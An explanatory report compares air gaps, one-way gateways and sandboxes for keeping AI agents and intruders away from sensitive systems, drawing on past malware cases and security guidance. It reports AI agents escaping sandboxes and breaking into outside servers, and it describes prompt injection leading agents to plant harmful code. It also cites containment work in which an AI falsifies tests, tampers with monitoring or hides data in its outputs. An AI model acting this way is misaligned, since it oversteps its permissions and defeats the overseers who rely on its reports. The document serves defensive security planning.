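| Firewalled network | A network link, with software that decides what may pass | Through a wrong rule, a flaw in the firewall or permitted traffic |
| Separate cloud account | The provider's machines, network and management system | Through a stolen password, a wrong permission or a flaw in the provider's isolation |
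| One-way gateway | A link that carries data in one direction only | Inside data that travels in the permitted direction |
| Air gap | People who carry data and equipment | Inside whatever they carry |

A one-way gateway, or data diode, often has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, so no signal can return, whatever the software on either side does. The gateway's direction determines what it protects. A power station can send readings out to its office network, and an attacker on that network can't use the link to send commands back. An intelligence agency may point the gateway inwards to bring in documents, which prevents secrets from leaving by that link but still allows a malicious document to enter.

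### Why disconnection works against unknown flaws

A remote attack works by sending data that the target's software handles wrongly. A firewall has to tell harmful data from harmless data, and it is also software that may have flaws. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents got out through the package store, which was supposed to be their only link to the outside, and a controlled one. With an air gap, there is no network link, so an attacker on the internet can't deliver the data, even if the target has flaws, known or unknown.

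An air gap also makes an attack harder to manage once it has begun. Intruders usually watch what their malware finds, correct its mistakes and send new instructions. Behind an air gap, the malware has to work without help or wait for someone to carry a drive across. According to the security company ESET, breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and only organised espionage groups have so far built full sets of tools for it.

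An air gap makes machines harder to update, because administrators have to carry in every update by hand. Isolated machines may therefore still have flaws that updates fixed on connected machines months earlier, and malware that does get in may easily exploit them.

Updates can also be harmful. In October 2026, the security company Kaspersky described malware it had found in a Windows update directory on a computer in Asia. *Hackers target government Windows systems in Asia with new malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the malware was made for a version of Windows that only government bodies use, and that Kaspersky suspected attackers had tampered with trusted software or its distribution. Nobody has said that this computer had an air gap, but an administrator who carried a tampered update to an isolated machine would bring the malware across the gap and install it.

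Suppliers can deliver equipment that someone has already altered, and maintenance engineers bring their own laptops. Insiders don't need to exploit a flaw, because they already have permission to use the system and can copy files or connect a device. Computers also give off radio waves, sound, light and heat, which malware can use to send small amounts of data to a nearby receiver.

### Rutkowska's case against physical separation

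In *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, Joanna Rutkowska (2014) argues that people trust separate machines too much, because the machines still have to exchange data and an attacker can exploit the software that receives it. Security then depends more on how complicated that software is than on whether the two sides share a computer.

Rutkowska's first example is Tor, a system that hides who is visiting a website. Some users run Tor on one computer and their web browser on another, so that an attack on the browser can't reach Tor directly. But the Tor computer still needs software to run its network card and get a network address, and the browser's computer can attack that software. An attack can also go from the Tor computer to the one with the user's documents. Moving files by USB drive also exposes the software that reads the drive.

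Qubes OS, an operating system that Rutkowska helped create, instead divides one computer into many virtual machines. One runs the network card's software and another runs the USB software. The IOMMU keeps these devices from accessing the other virtual machines' memory. An attacker who exploits the network card's software controls only that virtual machine, and the others communicate with it through a much simpler interface.

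The second example is everyday work with email. Rutkowska reads messages in one virtual machine, opens links in another and opens suspicious attachments in a third, which the system then discards. A separate compartment holds the encryption keys and decrypts messages without revealing the keys. Doing this with physical machines would take several computers, and users would probably save effort by using one for several purposes, which would remove much of the benefit.

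Rutkowska claims only that a small hypervisor is harder to attack than network or USB code, not that virtual machines are unbreakable. Rutkowska gives no measurements for the comparison and says the ratings come from experience and intuition. Rutkowska's company also developed Qubes.

Parts of Rutkowska's argument are out of date. In 2014 she wrote that nobody had publicly shown an attack on the processor's basic memory protection. Meltdown, published in 2018, was such an attack. In 2026 researchers and AI agents also found several serious flaws in the KVM hypervisor, though Qubes uses a different one, Xen. The Tor example involves two networked computers, so it is an argument against trusting separate machines, not against a strict air gap.

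An air gap limits how often an attacker can try, although the point about USB drives and disks still applies, as the failures below show. An attacker inside a virtual machine can probe the hypervisor all day and learn from each failure, which is how agents succeeded in several of the 2026 tests. An attacker who has to rely on a weekly USB drive gets one attempt a week and may never learn why it failed.

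The two approaches also work together. Qubes has a tool that turns an untrusted PDF into a safe one inside a disposable virtual machine, and an organisation with an air gap can do the same on a separate import computer before moving documents to the isolated system. The import computer needs to run as little software as possible, because it will receive the attacks meant for the isolated system.

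### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control systems had no internet connection. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, at least a year after its release. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security company Symantec, reports that the attackers first infected five organisations in Iran. They probably expected someone from these organisations to carry the malware to its target on a USB drive or an engineer's laptop, though nobody has publicly established exactly how it entered Natanz.

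The drives exploited a zero-day in Windows, whose developers had assumed that displaying a shortcut's icon was harmless. A specially made shortcut could run a program as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents, so even users who never opened an unknown file could infect their computers.

Once inside, Stuxnet needed no outside instructions to find a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, change the speed of the centrifuges, and hide the altered code from engineers who inspected the controllers. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed at the plant. Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 other computers around the world, mostly without harming them.

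Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw in August 2010, after Stuxnet had done its damage. Until then, even a fully patched Windows computer was vulnerable to the infected drives. Blocking unapproved drives might have prevented infection this way, but an engineer's infected laptop could still have carried Stuxnet across the air gap.

### The agent.btz infection of US military networks

In 2008, someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, agent.btz, spread unnoticed through both unclassified and classified systems. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident in *Defending a New Domain* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2010). He blamed it on a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

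*Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) describes fourteen months of embarrassment for the Pentagon that began with flash drives from a nearby stall. The air gap failed because staff used the same drives on both sides of it and Windows could automatically start a program when someone connected a drive.

In November 2008, the Pentagon banned removable drives. It allowed them again in February 2010, but only under strict conditions. Microsoft later stopped Windows from starting programs automatically from USB drives. The infection also contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command, which combined the military's network defence and attack units.

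### Recent campaigns against isolated government systems

The espionage group GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024, using tools that could reach isolated computers. ESET found this campaign and an earlier one in 2019 against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. ESET does not link the group to a particular state and could not find out how the attackers first got in.

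In the embassy attack, USB drives served as a slow connection in both directions. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any drive someone inserted. ESET believes the copy looked like an ordinary folder, so that a user would open it on the isolated computer. The malware then recorded details of that computer on the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the attackers received the details and chose further programs to send back on it, which ran without anyone opening them. ESET did not recover some parts of the system, including the one that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive.

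The air gap failed because the same drives went back and forth between connected and isolated computers. Using separate drives for each direction, and never returning an incoming drive to a connected computer, would have cut off the attackers' replies. It would not have prevented the first infection, which depended on a user opening a disguised program.

Attackers continue to build such tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign by APT37, a group that North Korea supports. The security company Zscaler discovered the campaign in December 2025. One tool hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with identically named shortcuts that start the malware. Another uses the drive to carry commands in and data out. Zscaler names no victims, so the campaign is better evidence of the group's capabilities than of actual damage.

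An infected USB drive reached Japanese army systems with no sign that anyone had targeted them. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports the army's findings of 15 September 2026. A soldier had brought the drive in against the rules, and a regional headquarters registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet, and skipped the virus check that the rules required for every use. They detected the malware in February 2025.

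The defence ministry says that the malware only copied itself and neither spread to the connected systems nor leaked data. An earlier account, *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026), suggests a wider problem. It relays a Nikkei Asia investigation of leaked army documents, which reported that six of eight tested drives were infected and that staff had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. Staff began to investigate because one computer was unusually slow. The army now records where each drive came from and has promised to enforce the virus checks. These checks find known malware, but would probably miss a new tool made for one target.

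### Radio, light, sound and heat

Malware on an isolated computer can send data out by changing something that a nearby device can measure. Researchers call this a covert channel. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and colleagues have done much of the research on these channels. *LED-it-GO* (2017) and *xLED* (2017) collect many of the measured data rates.

| Channel | Highest measured rate, in bits per second | Distance |
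|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from USB electronics | 4,800 | About 5–10 m |
| Hard drive's activity light | 4,000 | Within sight of a camera or light sensor |
| Radio waves on mobile phone frequencies | 1,000 | About 5–10 m |
| Radio waves from a video card | 480 | About 5–10 m |
| Keyboard lights | 150 | Within sight |
| Screen's power light | 20 | Within sight |
| Noise from a hard drive | 3 | Up to 2 m |

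The 5–10 metre range applies to the radio methods as a group. Newer work has added new channels more than it has increased speed. *RAMBO* (2024) used radio signals from a computer's memory to send hundreds of bits per second to a nearby receiver. *COVID-bit* (2022) used the power supply, and needed only ordinary user rights on the computer and a smartphone as the receiver. Its title advises keeping at least two metres away. *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver, which a visitor may forget to leave outside. *SPECTER* (October 2026) sends data by controlling the power to a USB device, but works only with hardware that supports such control.

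These rates are fast enough for small secrets but too slow for large collections of files. A 256-bit encryption key takes about half a second to send at 480 bits per second, and less than a minute and a half even through hard drive noise. Sending the contents of a 64-gigabyte USB drive through the fastest channel in the table would take more than three years.

Removable media are also more dangerous than covert channels because they can bring an attack in. Nearly all covert channels only send data out, so the attacker must first get malware onto the isolated computer by some other route and then place a receiver nearby. An attacker who got the malware in on a USB drive can usually take the data out the same way. ESET's white paper *Jumping the air gap* (2021) examined 17 toolkits built to attack isolated networks. All of them used USB drives, and ESET found no evidence that any used radio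 or sound.

Organisations that protect keys or similarly small secrets still have reason to keep phones and watches out of the room, cover indicator lights and shield the computers. For most others, controlling USB drives is the better use of money.

### Keeping AI tools away from a sensitive system

An organisation can let its staff use AI agents on connected computers while keeping a sensitive system behind an air gap. An agent that escapes its sandbox might then take over a developer's laptop or the office network, but it can't scan the isolated system or try to attack it, even if it runs on a more capable model or follows a prompt injection.

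An agent outside an air gap can still affect the system inside through the work it produces. Suppose a water company's engineers use a coding agent to write an update for their pump controllers, test it in the office and carry it to an isolated control room. If the agent made a mistake, or a prompt injection led it to add harmful code, the update will still run there with whatever rights the engineers give it. The air gap doesn't inspect the code, and nobody has to exploit a flaw. The same applies to settings files, packages that the agent selected, and repair instructions that a person reads on one screen and types into another.

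Harmful code that arrives this way has to work without feedback, since the agent can't see the isolated system or correct a failed attempt. Stuxnet shows that this is possible if the attacker knows the target well. An agent could know that much if engineers gave it the system's manuals, network plans and error logs to help it write better code. Withholding these documents makes an attack harder, but it also makes the agent less useful.

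People can also carry data across an air gap. For example, an engineer might copy an error message from the isolated system into a chatbot, and the message may contain passwords or customer records. Controls on USB drives don't stop people from retyping or photographing text.

The main defence is to treat AI-written code like any other delivery from an untrusted supplier. People who did not write the request can review the code, and engineers can build it from source on a clean machine and run it on an offline copy of the real system. Small updates are easier to review than large ones. These checks won't find every fault, particularly one that appears only on a certain date or with certain equipment. It therefore also helps to have an independent safety mechanism that the update can't change, such as a mechanical limit on a pump's pressure.

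### Running a model inside a disconnected network

Some organisations want AI tools to work directly on their secrets, so they install a model inside the isolated network. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud system with no internet connection. About 10,000 people could in principle use it. Microsoft kept the model static, so it could read files but not learn from them. This prevents one user's secrets from ending up in the model and reaching another user.

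In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. In August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run in their own buildings. Organisations can also download an open model and copy it to an offline machine without an agreement with its maker.

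In this arrangement, the air gap protects the outside world from the agent and stops secrets from leaving over the internet, but it does not protect the isolated network itself. An agent with a command line can delete files, misuse passwords or attack other computers on the same network. A classified network may join thousands of computers even though it is disconnected from the internet. If its owners relaxed their internal security because of the air gap, those computers may be easier to attack than ordinary ones.

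The agent therefore still needs a sandbox inside the air gap. It should also have few permissions, and a log should record its actions. Agents should share as few services as possible, because they can exchange messages through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did, even without internet access.

Prompt injection is still possible, because an attacker can hide instructions in a report that an analyst later carries across the air gap. The instructions might tell the agent to alter a summary, or to copy secret text into a document likely to be released. The attacker can't change a web page while the agent reads it, gets no immediate reply, and doesn't know what the agent can reach, so the attack is less likely to succeed than one on a connected agent.

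A model on an air-gapped network still comes from an outside supplier. The operator can check that nobody altered the files in transit, but no inspection can yet show that a large model has no hidden behaviour. The air gap also prevents the supplier from monitoring for misuse or shutting the model down remotely. Filters that run on the supplier's servers are missing unless the supplier packages them with the model, and someone has to carry in each update.

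An agent can also send data out through its reports and code if people take them to connected systems, and reviewers may not notice information hidden in the wording of a long document. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for monitoring everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, and requires a physical air gap around all other connections. Even so, the paper says that trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile. It predicts that some signals will remain in the timing and content of the outputs, and in failures that look like hardware faults. The main risk it describes is that a model could do a large computation in secret and send out only the short result, so it also recommends checking how the computers spend their processing time.

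## Which systems should be kept physically apart from AI tools?

An organisation should keep a system physically apart from AI tools if a breach could cause severe or permanent harm and the system can do its job without a live connection. A power plant's controls usually meet both conditions. A customer database that serves a website fails the second, and a public code repository usually fails both. For systems like the last two, a sandbox with tightly limited access is normally a better choice than physical separation.

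### The argument for separation

The case for separation has four premises:

1. Nobody can show that any software sandbox in common use is free of exploitable flaws.
2. Capable AI agents can search for such flaws cheaply.
3. A breach of some systems would cause severe or irreversible harm.
4. Physical separation removes the direct path from an agent to the system, whatever flaws the software has.

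If all four premises are true, physical separation makes the most sensitive systems safer. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on how likely a breach is and how much an air gap costs, which the premises don't cover.

AI-safety researchers made much of this argument before language models could run commands. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) considered how to confine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a then-hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities. It described virtual machines as a significant improvement but not free of bugs, and listed air-gapping as a way to keep an AGI off the internet. The same researchers developed the idea further in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They wanted to confine a dangerous AI, while most operators want to keep one sensitive system out of an AI tool's reach, but both goals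 depend on the same kinds of barrier.

Grattafiori had also ranked separate machines above virtual machines and containers in the 2016 NCC Group study. It is unclear whether any AI-safety text took the argument from that study.

### Can anyone show that a sandbox has no flaws?

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws for the main virtualisation and sandboxing products. Every product had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested there were many more. This evidence is old, but the flaws that people and AI agents found in Linux, KVM and QEMU in 2026 fit the same pattern.

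A product with no known flaws may still have some that attackers know about. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites an earlier estimate that a typical zero-day stayed hidden for five years after an exploit developer first found it. AI tools may since have shortened that time. The seL4 kernel comes closest to being an exception, but its proofs don't cover the programs around it, and the common agent products don't use it.

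Some systems should be kept physically apart from AI tools even when the tools run in hardened sandboxes that have held up in tests. Agents have failed to escape from well-configured containers in several tests, and one failed to escape from Firecracker, though a researcher later found a way out. Such results are good evidence that a sandbox is hard to break, which is enough for most systems. They can't show that it will hold for years against stronger models and flaws that nobody has published yet.

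The premise is therefore true, but it isn't enough to justify physical separation. Nearly all software might have undiscovered flaws, including the software on air-gapped computers, and people sensibly rely on it anyway. An operator also needs to consider how likely the sandbox is to fail and how much harm a failure would cause.

### Cheap searches help attackers and defenders

There is strong evidence that agents can cheaply search for ways out of a sandbox. Many of the escape attempts that Marchand and colleagues ran cost about a dollar each, though they used flaws that were already public. Finding new flaws takes more work, but an AI tool found Copy Fail in about an hour, and OpenAI's security model needed about 12 hours to break out of an updated virtual machine. In 2024, RAND estimated the market price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million.

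RAND also explains that monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker who has two zero-days but may fail against one who has fifty. In 2024, only capable states were likely to have that many. If agents make zero-days easy to obtain, smaller groups could become as dangerous as those states, and so could an agent that oversteps its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them. But it argues that established security mechanisms would prevent a large share of attacks if developers built them into agents from the start.

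Defenders can use the same tools. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI could propose repairs for the root cause of a flaw and help programmers write safer code. If defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, sandboxes will improve and the case for physical separation will weaken. So far, however, attackers have often exploited flaws before operators installed the fixes.

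An air gap limits the AI help available to people defending the most important systems, but they can keep much of it. Staff can use an agent on a connected computer to search a copy of the system's source code for flaws, then review the fixes and carry them into the isolated network. They can also install a model inside that network, though it will need its own sandbox.

The main drawback of keeping a system physically apart from AI tools is a slower response to attacks. An AI agent outside the gap can't watch the system live or stop an attack in progress. A one-way gateway can send the system's logs out for an AI tool to check, but a person still has to act on any warning. This delay may be acceptable for a system that changes slowly and has staff on site, but it matters more for a busy online service that faces new attacks every hour.

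### Which breaches would be severe or irreversible?

In 2015, hackers stole passwords from a Ukrainian power company and gained control of part of the grid, according to RAND. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an attacker could use industrial control software to force sudden changes in demand and push transformers, which can take years to replace, beyond their safe limits.

Few systems could cause harm on that scale. If an agent damages a code repository, its owners can usually restore an earlier version. Nobody can recall leaked customer records, but the company can warn customers, replace passwords and pay compensation. Stolen AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are also impossible to recall, and RAND points out that a thief can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

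*SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends "bounded deployment" for high-risk or irreversible actions. An AI system would have limited authority, people could observe and reverse its actions, and staff could run the equipment without it. This keeps more of AI's benefits than full separation does.

Bounded deployment has a weakness, because software usually enforces the limits. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox may also get past a rule that restricts it to making recommendations. Bounded deployment is safer if something outside the agent's reach, such as a mechanical valve that opens at a fixed pressure, enforces the most important limits.

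### What does separation leave exposed?

An air gap blocks attacks over a direct network connection, but people can still carry an attack across in drives, updates and equipment. Harm can also start outside the isolated system. In another example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, an attacker makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the resulting power surges burn out transformers. The thermostats are in customers' buildings, so isolating the power company's controls would not stop this attack.

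Babcock and colleagues concluded that air-gapping a laboratory would not be enough to contain an AGI, because an AI inside could still falsify its tests, tamper with the monitoring or make lasting changes to the hardware. The same applies when any organisation installs a model inside an isolated network.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests a way to get some of the benefit of full separation while keeping a link to the model. The model is isolated, and people use it only through a very narrow interface. This leaves far less software to trust, and the interface may be simple enough to check thoroughly.

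*Guillotine* (2025) proposes a special hypervisor for powerful AI models, with physical safeguards in case the software fails. A machine could disconnect the network cables, or operators could flood the data centre. This approach is more convenient than permanent separation because the connection works normally until an emergency, but it only helps if someone notices the emergency in time. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its tests eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

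### Patches, cost and convenience

Separation delays patches because someone has to carry each one in. It also weakens the many security tools that rely on regular updates over the internet. F5, which sells products for such networks, warns on its page *AI security for air-gapped networks* that defences become "progressively blind" as their lists of known attacks go out of date.

Fast patching has limits too. RAND suggests that organisations facing serious criminals install critical updates on their main systems within seven days. Attacks using Copy Fail were reported before many operators had a patch to install. An isolated system would have stayed unpatched for longer, but an attacker on the internet could not have reached it. The delay matters more if staff often bring in outside files or if many people use the isolated network, because an attack that gets in can exploit old flaws that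 are still unpatched.

A harder objection to answer is that air-gapping places a significant burden on developers, as *The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledges. Weaker barriers already cause problems. *ClawLess* (2026) observes that virtual machines prevent agents from doing tasks that involve the host. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, from anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents seem to run them without any sandbox.

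An inconvenient barrier can also fail because people get around it. Babcock and colleagues worried that a researcher who reached the limits of a secure system would disable something important to finish the work. If engineers connect an isolated system to the office network for an afternoon because copying files is slow, an AI agent on that network can reach a machine that has missed months of updates. A virtual machine whose restrictions staff leave in place could be safer than an air gap they regularly bypass. Organisations that choose separation therefore need to budget for the staff and equipment that make it bearable.

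### What CISA and its partners recommend for industrial systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint advice from nine government agencies in seven countries, including Australia's cyber security centre. The agencies published it on 3 December 2025, before the escapes and break-ins of 2026. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in a power station or water works.

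The document states that following it is voluntary and that it does not override existing laws. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It does not call for an air gap between AI and operators' equipment.

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial systems, because the models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way of returning to ordinary automation or manual control.

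The agencies prefer designs in which the industrial network sends out selected data and the AI system has no persistent access to that network. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend sending it one way, through a holding area where it is checked. A company could then use an AI tool to predict when a generator will need repair without giving the tool access to the generator.

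Letting a system send data out but not accept commands is less strict than an air gap, and the protection depends on how the operator builds it. A one-way hardware gateway blocks commands from outside, but if the operator uses ordinary software to send the data, a flaw in that software could open a path back in.

The agencies also warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI features that need an internet connection. Installing one as a replacement part could connect a system that had been kept separate. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers whether the device can work without continuous internet access, and to make sure they can switch the AI features off.

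Some of the advice applies even if the equipment is fully isolated. Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents remain valuable to attackers for years. The agencies recommend protecting them and not sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models that outside companies host. They also want staff to keep practising manual operation, because people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

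### What RAND recommends for AI model weights

RAND's 2024 report is about how AI companies can prevent theft of their model weights, a different problem from sandboxing, but it also links the strength of isolation to the attackers a company expects. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measure for isolating the weights |
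|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, with no separate network |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Storage only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted ways of using the weights, of which an isolated network is one |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on how much data can leave |
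| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that can't release the weights |

RAND's security levels are not binding. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and leaves others to decide which level a model needs. Even SL3 does not require an isolated network. A company can instead let its researchers use the weights through software that is hard to abuse, or through a link that releases very little data.

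At SL4, the limit on outgoing data should be physical, such as a slow cable. RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' total size each year, so that copying everything would take 20 years. But it warns that a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy. If a tenth of the data were enough, the theft would take two years. This method suits very large files and would do little to protect a password or a short secret document.

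RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about the measures that would slow work the most.

As one of its SL4 measures, RAND recommends placing a program inside the protected system that keeps trying to contact the internet, so that the operator learns quickly if isolation has failed. This would be useful for anyone who runs agents, and it would probably have revealed the mistake that left Anthropic's hacking tests connected to the internet for months.

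### How later work has changed RAND's advice

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has started to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). The first version is a draft that companies can choose to adopt. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

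The draft requires an air gap around the whole network where a company develops its most sensitive models. Inside that network, the weights are kept in separate enclosures that run only approved code. AI models can run research experiments on the isolated network, but only in confined environments outside these enclosures. The design therefore uses an air gap against outside attackers and internal barriers against the company's own AI.

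Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. They expect defences against foreign spies to help, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to later versions. They also leave open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure the encrypted connections between distant sites against hostile states. Nor do they settle whether screening can reliably detect harmful material in the data a company brings in, since current methods fail against skilled attackers.

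In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These are much harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal a valuable idea in a short conversation. An air gap works best for something an organisation can keep in one place. The report identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and RAND again calls its framework descriptive, not prescriptive.

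### A worked comparison of three systems

Suppose an organisation wants to use AI agents in work connected with a public code repository, a customer database and a power plant's controls. For each system, it can run the agents in one of three ways:

- **Hardened container:** the agent works on a copy of the material, can contact only approved addresses, and can't publish changes itself.
- **Virtual machine with tight access:** the agent runs in a minimal virtual machine and requests only the data it needs. A program outside the virtual machine holds the passwords and keys, an arrangement that Anthropic also suggests for high-security uses.
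- **Air gap:** the agents stay on other computers with no connection to the system, and people carry reviewed work across.

The organisation can compare these by adding the expected loss from a serious breach to the cost of the barrier:

yearly total = chance of a breach in a year × loss from a breach + yearly cost of the barrier

All the numbers below are invented to show the method, because nobody has reliable figures for these risks. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious breach through an agent or its work is 2% with the container, 0.5% with the virtual machine and 0.05% with the air gap. The last figure is above zero because people can still carry something harmful across the gap.

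| Invented figure | Code repository | Customer database | Power plant's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a serious breach | $200,000 | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Yearly cost of the container | $2,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly cost of the virtual machine | $10,000 | $80,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly cost of the air gap | $300,000 | $3 million | $4 million |

The cost of each barrier includes lost time and lost business. An air gap is especially expensive for the database because a website could no longer look up customers' orders. For the database with a container, the total is 2% of $20 million, or $400,000, plus $20,000 for the container, which comes to $420,000. The other totals are calculated the same way, and the lowest for each system is in bold.

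| Yearly total | Code repository | Customer database | Power plant's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | **$6,000** | $420,000 | $40.1 million |
| Virtual machine | $11,000 | **$180,000** | $10.3 million |
| Air gap | $300,100 | $3.01 million | **$5 million** |

**The code repository** needs only a hardened container. The code is already public, so the main danger is that an agent adds something harmful to it. If a breach would cost more than about $533,000, the virtual machine becomes cheaper overall. A breach of a popular package that thousands of companies install automatically could easily cost more than that. In that case the organisation should also count its users' losses and have someone review every change before release.

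**The customer database** should have a virtual machine with tight access. This would remain the best choice even if agents became much more capable, because the yearly chance of a breach with the virtual machine would have to rise from 0.5% to almost 15% before an air gap became cheaper. The database's use matters more. If it were an old archive that staff rarely opened, and isolating it cost less than $170,000 a year, an air gap would be best. If the agent needed only a test copy with invented customers, a container would be enough, because a breach might cost less than $4 million.

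**The power plant's controls** should have an air gap, but this choice depends more on the assumptions. If the yearly chance of a breach with the virtual machine were below 0.235%, about half the assumed figure, the virtual machine would be cheaper overall. Evidence that hardened sandboxes prevent escapes could therefore change the decision, but it would have to be much stronger than a few tests in which agents failed to escape. The air gap would also lose its advantage if careless use of USB drives raised its yearly chance of a breach above 0.315%, or if it cost more than $9.3 million a year.

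The plant's engineers may still want an AI tool to study the equipment's readings. A one-way gateway would allow this and keep most of the protection.

The method treats a 0.5% chance each year of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million a year. A company that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to pay more to avoid it. Dollars are also a poor measure of injuries and deaths. The breach figures are guesses, so an operator should try a range of them and see whether the choice changes.

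The result also depends on whose losses count. A long power cut would hurt hospitals, businesses and households much more than it would hurt the company that owns the plant. If the company counted only its own share, say $500 million, the yearly total would be $2.8 million with the virtual machine and $4.25 million with the air gap. The company would choose the virtual machine, even though the air gap would be better for society as a whole. This difference is a reason for governments to set minimum rules for such systems instead of relying on voluntary advice.
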